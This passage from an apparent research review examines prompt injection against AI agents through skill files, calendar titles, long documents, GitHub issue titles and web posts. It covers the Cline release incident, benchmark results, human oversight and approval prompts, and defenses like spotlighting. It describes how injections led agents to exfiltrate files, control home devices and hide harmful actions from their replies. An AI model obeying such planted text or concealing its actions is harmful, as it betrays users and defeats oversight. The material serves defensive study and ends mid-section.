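These detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would do against prose like EchoLeak's. The agent's existing classifier and a set of 25 text patterns selected the candidate pages, and three language models then had to recognize the injection. Injections that all of them missed never entered the collection. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on pages from the same collection as the test, which can matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple detector on one kind of attack, it caught 90% of new examples of that kind and none of any other.

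The collection does suit a comparison with visibility filters, because Chen and colleagues kept a page only if its injection appeared in the screenshot and in three text formats. If their check worked, an ideal visibility filter would remove almost none of these injections, while a lightweight detector catches most of them.

How much a detector hinders an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can try again. If the detector catches a share d of wordings and each attempt is independent, the attacker needs 1 ÷ (1 − d) attempts on average to find a wording that passes. That is 50 attempts if d is 98%, 5 if it is 80% and about 2.4 if it is 59%. The detector will usually give the same text the same label, so the attacker can then send that wording to everyone.

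Having to make fifty attempts would deter someone who copies an injection from a blog post, but not someone with a program that writes new ones. Chen and colleagues built a program that starts with a real injection, runs it against an agent and uses the response to revise the text, making up to 64 attempts for each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. After revision, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

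These success rates measure how quickly an attacker can learn to get a model to follow injected instructions. The agents had no separate detector, so the rates don't show how much one would slow the attacker down. The experiment also gave the attacking program a detailed account of each failure. A real attacker can get some of this information by subscribing to the product and sending test emails to their own account.

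The revised injections succeeded more often at altering a model's answer than at making it take an action, such as changing a file or sending a message. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 41% of the tasks where the goal was only to alter its answer and 8% of those that required an action. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%.

Detectors are therefore worth using for most agents, but they don't make powerful agents safe. Vardanyan considers even a very small failure rate unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and could send the EchoLeak email to any employee whose address they knew.

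## Instructions buried in long documents and lists: skill files and calendar invitations

The EchoLeak email relied on ordinary wording. An attacker can also put an odd request deep in a long file, where a person may never reach it. The clearest examples involve skill files, which contain instructions that users install so an agent can do a particular job.

### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description. The rest of the file gives instructions, such as how to edit a PowerPoint presentation or use a company's online service, and can refer to scripts and other documents in the folder. Users can write skills themselves, but most come from third-party developers, who publish them in code repositories and on marketplaces. To install a skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user puts the folder in the project's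 skills directory.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the names and descriptions of all installed skills go into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The model receives a skill's body only when it decides the skill suits the user's request, and the other files only when the body refers to them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in a description therefore reaches the model before the user has asked for anything, even if the agent never uses the skill.

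In an email or a web page, an instruction to the agent is suspicious because the agent is reading the text for information. But users want the agent to follow the instructions in a skill file, so a detector that looks for instructions would flag every skill, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text would have to ignore skills altogether. A defense therefore has to judge whether each instruction is harmful, which is hard because skills often describe systems the model has never encountered. A line that tells the agent to upload finished work to a certain server could be part of a company's backup routine or an attempt to steal the work.

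### One extra line in a PowerPoint skill

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, showed that an attacker needs to change very little in a skill file. They added a line to Anthropic's published skill for editing PowerPoint files, telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server.

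They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill and twice more to run Python commands, and the researchers chose the option to allow the action and not be asked again. That permission also covered the backup script, which was a Python command, so the upload ran without another prompt. Claude Code's closing summary described the upload as a backup.

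In Claude's web version, network rules blocked the upload, so the researchers changed the skill to make Claude's answer include a link whose address contained a password from the last slide. Opening the link would leak the password. They found that the attack worked equally well from the file's description and its body. They give no success rates, and the upload in Claude Code depended on the user having granted a blanket permission.

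A visibility filter would have removed nothing, because the added line was ordinary text in a file the user could open, and the script was a readable program in the same folder.

### The Skill-Inject benchmark

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. Its 202 test cases paired injections with user tasks, using 23 skills for work such as document processing, payments and healthcare. In 76 cases the injected instruction was to do something an agent should never do, such as deleting the whole file system. The other 126 were contextual, meaning the same action could be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances, as with the PowerPoint backup. The researchers tested the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with models from 2025.

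Without further guidance, the agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. These figures are hard to interpret, since a user might have wanted the backup. The researchers therefore added a policy to the system prompt that either authorized the action or forbade it. The next table gives the average for three models, in percent, including when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description.

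| Policy in the system prompt | Injection in the body only | Injection in the body and description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 64.5 |
| Forbids the action | 26.1 | 43.7 |
| Authorizes the action | 43.1 | 50.1 |

The agents followed a forbidden instruction in about a quarter of runs and an authorized one in less than half. A policy that states whether an instruction is allowed therefore helps, but it doesn't make the agents reliable in either case. One sentence planted in the description canceled most of the benefit of the warning.

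Contextual injections also succeeded more often when the harmful step was in a script (71.8%) than when it was written out in the skill file (53.8%). In many cases, the model ran the script without reading it.

The results varied much more between models for injections that an agent should never follow. The researchers also placed 36 of these injections at five different lines of the same file and counted how many succeeded at least once.

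| Model | Success on a single attempt (%) | Success at one or more of five lines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

The two columns come from different sets of injections, so the comparison is rough. The researchers conclude that the attacker's choice of line matters more than the user's request. But five attempts with the same line would also succeed more often than one, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, an attacker can test several lines before publishing the one that works.

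The researchers also asked language models to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of those with injections. Most models still rejected a skill when a policy had authorized its unusual step. Such screening would catch many attacks, but a company that used it would regularly have to overrule it for its own skills.

The benchmark places its injected lines among a skill's real instructions. In one skill for Python projects, the seventh item in a list of working principles is worded as a data security procedure. It instructs the agent to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals. A filter for hidden text would keep this item along with the others.

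### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have published many malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal assistant agent OpenClaw. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. A campaign made public in February 2026 as ClawHavoc used fake error messages to get users to paste in an encoded command. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

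The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Later totals are less certain. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, while *ASTELD* credits that number to another security company, Bitdefender, which had scanned more than 10,700 skills. *ASTELD* also gives a later total of 1,184, including 354 from a single publisher.

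Two other teams examined the skills themselves. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills found by scanning ClawHub and confirmed by hand. The count includes copies under new names or authors, so there may be fewer distinct attacks. The team did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so the site may have held more malicious skills.

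*MalSkillBench* (2026) covers 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 607 (86%) offered an ordinary task but first required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. The study attributes this uniformity to a few large campaigns and classes most of the skills as an old kind of software fraud in a new setting.

A filter for hidden text would have done little against these skills, because text that asks a person to install something works only if the person can see it. The encoded command in ClawHavoc was also visible, although few people could have told what it did.

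Real attacks also differ from the laboratory ones. The PowerPoint experiment and *Skill-Inject* test attacks in which the agent obeys a harmful line without the user noticing, whereas most of the ClawHub skills tricked someone into installing malware. Some skills did manipulate the agent with words alone, such as two in the *MalSkillBench* collection that rewrote the agent's identity and goals. Such skills may be more common than the collections suggest, since a scanner can recognize known malware more easily than one harmful sentence among many instructions.

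### Event titles in Google Calendar

A user who asks an assistant about the week ahead wants times and places, not the exact wording of every entry. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistants that exploits this. The researchers sent calendar invitations with instructions for Gemini in the event titles. Depending on the recipient's settings, Google Calendar shows an invitation before the recipient responds, so the attacker needed only the recipient's email address.

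When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent fetched the list, including the event titles, and passed it to the main model. As a safeguard, Google allowed only the main model to start other agents, such as the one that controls home devices. The attacker got around this by planting titles that instructed the main model to wait until the user next wrote something like "thanks" before acting. In the demonstrations, Gemini opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler, deleted an event and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. It also sent the titles of the user's other meetings to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them.

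The researchers list 14 scenarios and rate ten of them high risk or worse. Not all 14 were new demonstrations. An earlier blog post had already shown how to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, and the researchers describe a self-spreading email only as an extension of their method for stealing data. They experimented on their own accounts and report no success rates.

It is unclear whether users saw less than the assistant read. The researchers call the instructions hidden, but the titles were ordinary text with nothing to conceal them. In describing the attacks, the researchers do not say whether Gemini's screen shortened the list of events. In several attacks Gemini repeated the planted text in its output, where the user could have noticed it. Users had less chance of noticing it in the calendar itself, because calendar programs usually cut long titles to fit the space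 and these titles ran to several sentences. The titles also began with text that imitated technical markers, which a user might have taken for a glitch.

A visibility filter would have had nothing to examine, because Gemini received the titles as records from the calendar service, without colors, sizes or positions. A developer could instead cut every title to the few words shown on the screen. This would probably have stopped these attacks, but it would also damage legitimate titles, and a shorter injection would still get through. Giving the assistant only the events shown on the screen would be worse, since it could no longer answer questions about later events.

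Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injections. According to Google, all users had these protections before the paper came out. None of the changes depends on whether the user could see the title. The researchers estimate that their own proposed defenses would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they only rescored the risks and did not attack the improved system.

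### Whether burying a line costs the attacker anything

If models, like human readers, paid less attention to buried text, burying an instruction to hide it from people would also make it less effective. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this, because it found that models often used information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the beginning or end.

In short lists, burying an instruction does not appear to make models less likely to follow it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) also found no reliable effect in prompts of ten items, though an exploratory test with 30 items suggested that burial begins to matter at greater lengths. Neither study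 tested injections, but a harmful seventh item in a list of principles is close to the first study's setup, and nothing in that study suggests that the model would overlook it.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in papers under review, résumés, email threads and code changes that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the same injected text worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than near the front. In code reviews, the attack success rate rose from 53% with the injection on the first line to 87% with it on the last. With 100 documents per task, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

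Newer models also follow injections in long documents. The strongest hand-written attack in the benchmark is written as a message from someone in authority, such as the organizers of the conference reviewing the paper. Across the four tasks, it succeeded in 61% of cases against GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when the documents contained no injection.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a different pattern. It tested attacks that try to plant false memories in an assistant through a document, with the injection placed at five positions. A defense marked the document as untrusted, and the attacker wrote the injection with that defense in mind. The table gives the success rates in percent for two kinds of injection, one aimed at the agent's actions and the other at the model's behavior.

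| Position of the injection | Kimi K2.6, actions | Kimi K2.6, behavior | GPT-5.5, actions | GPT-5.5, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| A quarter of the way in | 16 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| Halfway | 12 | 58 | 2 | 8 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 14 | 53 | 1 | 7 |
| After the document | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

For Kimi K2.6, the most effective places for an injection were all inside the document, where a reader is also least likely to look. This may be because text before or after a document looks less like part of it. GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks, and position made little difference.

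In a third study, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in machine learning papers published before November 2022 and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to review them. In 5,600 runs, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones.

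These studies used different models, wording and documents, which may be why their results differ on the best position for an injection. The surrounding text could matter as much as the distance from the top. In *It's a TRAP!* (2025), a test of web agents, nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on a copy of a professional networking site were in the "About" section of a profile. No position protects against injection in all of these tests, and in two of them the model was more likely to follow an instruction further down. An attacker can therefore put an instruction where readers are most likely to skip it, possibly without making it less effective.

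### Length and defenses

Length also weakens some defenses that don't depend on visibility. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore injected instructions. Injections succeeded against it at most 1% of the time on three earlier benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% of the time on the long documents. Against PromptLocate, which cuts out the passage it identifies as injected, the success rate rose from 0% to 45%.

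This comparison may exaggerate the effect of length. The researchers say they used the same attack on all the benchmarks, but the long-document figures equal the averages they report for the authority attack, which is stronger than the simpler attacks. They did find an effect of length in a separate test, where they added harmless text to an input. They don't know whether the extra text dilutes the signal a defense relies on or whether the position of the injection changes its influence.

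The nine detectors that the researchers tried had similar trouble: several flagged almost every document, and others flagged none. PIShield never flagged a clean document but missed between 13% and 85% of the injections, depending on the task. Checking each document one segment at a time did not solve the problem. False alarms add up over segments, as they do over an agent's screenshots. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of clean 50-segment documents.

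### Hidden instructions in papers under review

Torrielli and colleagues hid their planted instructions from human reviewers, so an ideal visibility filter would have removed all of them, but it would have left the same request in normal type in an appendix. The study therefore shows that the assistants often obey instructions in a long paper, but not that an author needs to hide them.

According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review. The instructions tell a language model to include certain phrases in its report, which would expose reviewers who had broken the rules by uploading a paper to a chatbot. Nihar Shah, who led a similar effort at the ICML 2026 conference, says it identified hundreds of reviewers.

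Some NeurIPS reviewers found the instructions anyway. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word, which made some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. If he had run a visibility filter before reading, he would not have rejected the paper for that reason, but the filter would also have let a reviewer who broke the rules upload the paper to a chatbot undetected.

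## Whether people notice: the Cline issue title and the approval prompt

People can miss a line deep in a long file because few of them read that far. The text behind a February 2026 incident at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, was in the title of a public GitHub issue, one of the most prominent places on the page. An automated agent acted on it without anyone having to read it first.

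### From an issue title to an unauthorized release

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. It started whenever someone opened an issue, and it could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. The issue's title went directly into its prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could give the agent instructions, as the security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026). On his own copy of the project, Khan used titles that told the agent to install a software package, and it did so in every attempt.

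Installing a package can run a script, so an attacker could take control of the temporary machine. That machine had few permissions, but it shared a cache (files that automated jobs store and reuse to save time) with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version. The attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then store altered ones under the same names. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, the attacker's code could copy the tokens that let their holder publish new versions of Cline.

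Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) explains that the team then tried to revoke the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 10 an anonymous emailer told Khan that they still had working tokens. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all the tokens. On February 17 someone used the npm token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

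This version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw, the assistant agent that ClawHub serves. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and says nobody gained access to user data. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

Nobody has established how many machines were affected. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). A security vendor's blog post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, refers to machines in its title but counts downloads in its text. One developer can download a package several times, and automated build systems do so routinely. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, and Rizwan gives no count.

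Cline has since removed the agent, and Rizwan says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no command-line access. The jobs that publish releases no longer use the shared cache or long-lived npm tokens. None of these changes depends on whether text in an issue is visible. Stripping hidden comments, which stopped every attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed, would have left the issue title unchanged.

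### Who could have read the title

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue that a since-deleted account opened on the evening of January 27, New York time. The title was a performance complaint followed by an instruction to install a package before continuing. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site. Khan is more cautious about the cause and considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but not a proven one.

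To catch the title, a maintainer would have had to look at the issue list during those five minutes and know what the agent would do with the title. Even then, it might have been too late, because the agent started as soon as the issue appeared.

In this case, the person who seems to have read a visible injection was the attacker. Khan had tested his titles in a public copy of the project, where they were visible from January 2. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found them there, because the title of the January issue closely followed Khan's. He thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, but he objects to Cline's low severity rating for the unauthorized release. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

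### WASP: injections that any user could post

A stranger can add an issue title to a site without controlling the site. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this kind of access. It uses working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a Reddit-style forum. The attacker can open issues, write posts and comment, but cannot change a page's layout or add pop-ups. The user asks for something simple, such as a thumbs-up on an issue. The injected post claims that the agent must first do something else, such as delete the user's project, add the attacker as an owner or send a private message with an advertisement.

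The researchers used a language model to judge, from the agent's reasoning and actions, whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task, and a program to check whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal on the site. Depending on the model and setup, injections diverted agents in 16% to 86% of the 84 cases, but agents completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%.

Half of the cases stated the whole request in the post. In the other half, the post told the agent to follow a link whose address contained the malicious instruction. A person reading the post would have to inspect the address to find the instruction. The table gives separate percentages for the two halves, for agents without a warning about injections.

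| Model | Diverted, request in the post | Diverted, request in the link | Completed, request in the post | Completed, request in the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 41 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 62 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74 | 98 | 24 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31 | 86 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 81 | 7 | 0 |

The link version diverted every model more often, perhaps because the post did not reveal what the attacker wanted. For o1 and the two Claude models, the fully readable version led to more completed attacks. The researchers suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, often could not see the whole address. A filter that checks only the page's displayed text would keep both versions of the post.

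The wording was crude, with capital letters and claims of urgency, and few people would believe that they had to delete a project to add a thumbs-up. The injections still diverted agents, so how obvious a text is to a person is a poor guide to its effect on a model. The attacker also knew what the user had asked for. When the researchers withheld this information, the diversion rate fell from 50% to 32% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. Both models had a warning in their instructions.

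Hijacked agents often clicked the wrong element or drifted back to the user's task before completing the attack. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence" and expected attacks to succeed more often as agents improved.

Later work only partly tests that prediction. *AgentWatcher* (2026) still used GPT-4o for WASP and examined only the agent's first response to the injection, so it measured whether the agent was diverted, not whether it completed the attacker's task. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested their own defense on an extended version of WASP with Qwen3.8-27B. We can infer little from either result about the leading commercial agents of late 2026.

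Other benchmarks include newer models, which were not consistently harder to attack. In *It's a TRAP!*, injections succeeded in about 25% of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 completed 89% of the harmless tasks there, so incompetence probably explains little of its lower rate. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, reports an average injection success rate of 19.6%, with 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

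### Attacks that had to stay out of the reply

An agent's user may see neither the injected post nor the steps the agent takes after reading it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. In most scenarios, participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

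In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled the text of a marketing email and had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack worked, the user received an ordinary-looking summary and missed the deadline.

Most agent programs offer a history of the agent's steps, but it is long and hard to follow. The model's written reasoning is also long, and the leading developers typically don't show it in full. People delegate tasks to avoid reading the material, so the reply is often the only part they read. Some interfaces also hide some of the text, such as calendar programs that cut off long event titles.

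The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not every scenario required concealment. Of the 41, 32 required both the action and an acceptable reply, seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

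Concealment made the attacks much harder. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply also met the scenario's conditions only 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In many of the other cases, a careful user might have learned from the reply that something was wrong, but only after the agent had acted. Some scenarios set conditions on the reply besides concealment, so these figures don't measure concealment alone.

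Attackers in the competition saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organizers asked developers to switch off their separate filters. Because of these advantages, Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Still, participants beat even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results.

The texts didn't have to be hidden from people. The organizers placed them where an outsider could plausibly write, such as reviews, code comments, descriptions of proposed code changes, and advertisements on a page.

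### People working with a compromised agent

A user watching the agent could in principle notice an attack and intervene, as Cao and colleagues acknowledged when they tested injections on screens. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. The researchers gave 303 people realistic work with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, without presenting it as a security test. The agent was compromised in all nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation.

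Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7%, or about eight people, identified it correctly, though 75.3% had felt confident they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, which the researchers attribute to the experts' trust in the agent's procedure over its output. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

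The study measured whether people noticed an attack from its effects, not whether they noticed injected text on a page. Some of that text was hidden, so participants could not have been expected to read it. The results also come from constructed tasks, where mistakes had no consequences for participants outside the experiment.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing what people notice on a screen. Participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on pages designed to manipulate visitors. They watched a recording of the agent's work and could let it play or skip an action they disagreed with. According to the summary by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental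 effort. The manipulation was aimed at human visitors, so it may have been easier for people to recognize than an instruction written for an agent.

People can miss a hidden defect even when they actively supervise an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The defects were not injections, but a supervisor faces the same kind of problem when an agent inserts a backdoor on an attacker's orders.

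### What people approve

Many developers rely on approval prompts, which require a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The prompt gives the person a chance to stop an attack, but it usually shows only the action, not the text that caused it.

Hossain and colleagues describe an agent whose user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A supplier's note contains an injection that makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full data.

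The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests were harmless, and half violated the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
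| These details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People shown the ordinary short prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Showing more evidence helped but roughly doubled the time per decision. The last design's advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the estimate is also compatible with no difference.

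Real approval prompts probably work worse than these figures suggest. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while in ordinary use nearly all are harmless, so people have less reason to look closely. Participants also made only 12 decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command to run a setup script but not what the script did.

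In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample was small and the habits were self-reported. Such permissions are risky. In the experiment with the altered PowerPoint skill, one let the upload run without another prompt. Choosing "Allow Once" each time isn't necessarily safer if the person doesn't read the request.

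Developers' figures can also mislead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer approval prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access. That figure doesn't show how often users accepted the remaining prompts. Even a high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, since most requests are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines instead of growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so one refusal may not end an attack.

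When an injection makes an agent request an action such as a payment, the approval prompt shows the user the same request whether the instruction was in visible text or in an HTML comment.

### Is visible text safer because someone could read it?

A reader can stop an attack only if they see the text before the agent acts, recognize it as an attack and are able to intervene. In the Cline case, the agent started immediately.

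The best defense of the claim concerns later readers. Moderators, auditors and other visitors can find a visible injection and report it, which may protect the agents that arrive afterwards. This can work even if each reader is unlikely to notice. If each reader notices and reports the text with probability p, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n readers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

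No study here measures p for injected text on a page, but the two detection rates from the study by Li and colleagues can stand in for it. At 2.7%, the text would need 26 readers for a better than even chance of a report and 85 for a 90% chance. At 8.6%, it would need 8 and 26 readers for the same chances. A busy forum post could reach these numbers within minutes. Real readers may do worse, since many who notice something odd will not report it, and the same wording may fool every reader.

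The argument is strongest where many people read a text that stays in place. Relying on people to notice offers little protection against an email to one employee, a page that a site shows only to agents, or an issue whose author changes the title after five minutes. A later report also doesn't help the first victims. Protection depends on the speed of repair too, and Cline had a full report of its flaw for more than five weeks before it acted.

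People can also discover hidden text later. A judge noticed blank space in a printed motion, and a reviewer found hidden instructions after converting a paper to Word. GH Archive would have preserved the Cline attacker's request even in a hidden comment. Automated audits may find hidden injections more easily than visible ones, as the detectors in the BrowseSafe tests did.

The earlier calculation of how much a filter cuts successful attacks can also account for people stopping visible injections. In that calculation, k was the success rate of visible injections divided by that of hidden ones. If models follow both equally often, and people stop 8.6% of visible attacks in time but no hidden ones, k is about 0.91. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hidden text and every blocked attacker switches to visible text. Successful attacks would then fall by 5% to 7%, depending on which web count supplies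 the share of hidden injections. If only half of the blocked attackers switched, successful attacks would fall by 31% to 45%, compared with 28% to 41% if nobody noticed anything.

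## Defenses that treat visible and hidden text alike

Visibility filters, detectors and human readers all have to find the injected text, and each misses some of it. Other defenses mark or trim everything that comes from outside, or limit what an agent can do after reading it. They do this without searching for injections, so they apply equally to visible and hidden ones.

### Marking untrusted content

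Spotlighting, an early defense of this kind, alters untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

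The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, a plain instruction to ignore such requests barely helped. Delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it from over 50% to about 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well with it.

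Later tests of spotlighting were much less favorable. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that it was only marginally successful on Gemini 2.0, even against attacks that Google DeepMind had developed on an undefended model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that fixed attacks on an agent with spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time.

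In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both fixed and generated attacks, spotlighting made no consistent difference. Across two models, three kinds of task and both kinds of attack, the attack success rate with spotlighting was lower than with no defense in five comparisons, higher in six and equal in one.

Spotlighting gives the model better information about where text came from, but the model can still follow injected instructions. The role labels that Ye and colleagues studied have the same weakness. However, spotlighting interferes little with the model's tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 66% of its tasks under attack with spotlighting, compared with 61% with no defense and 32% with a detector.

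### Keeping only the lines a task needs

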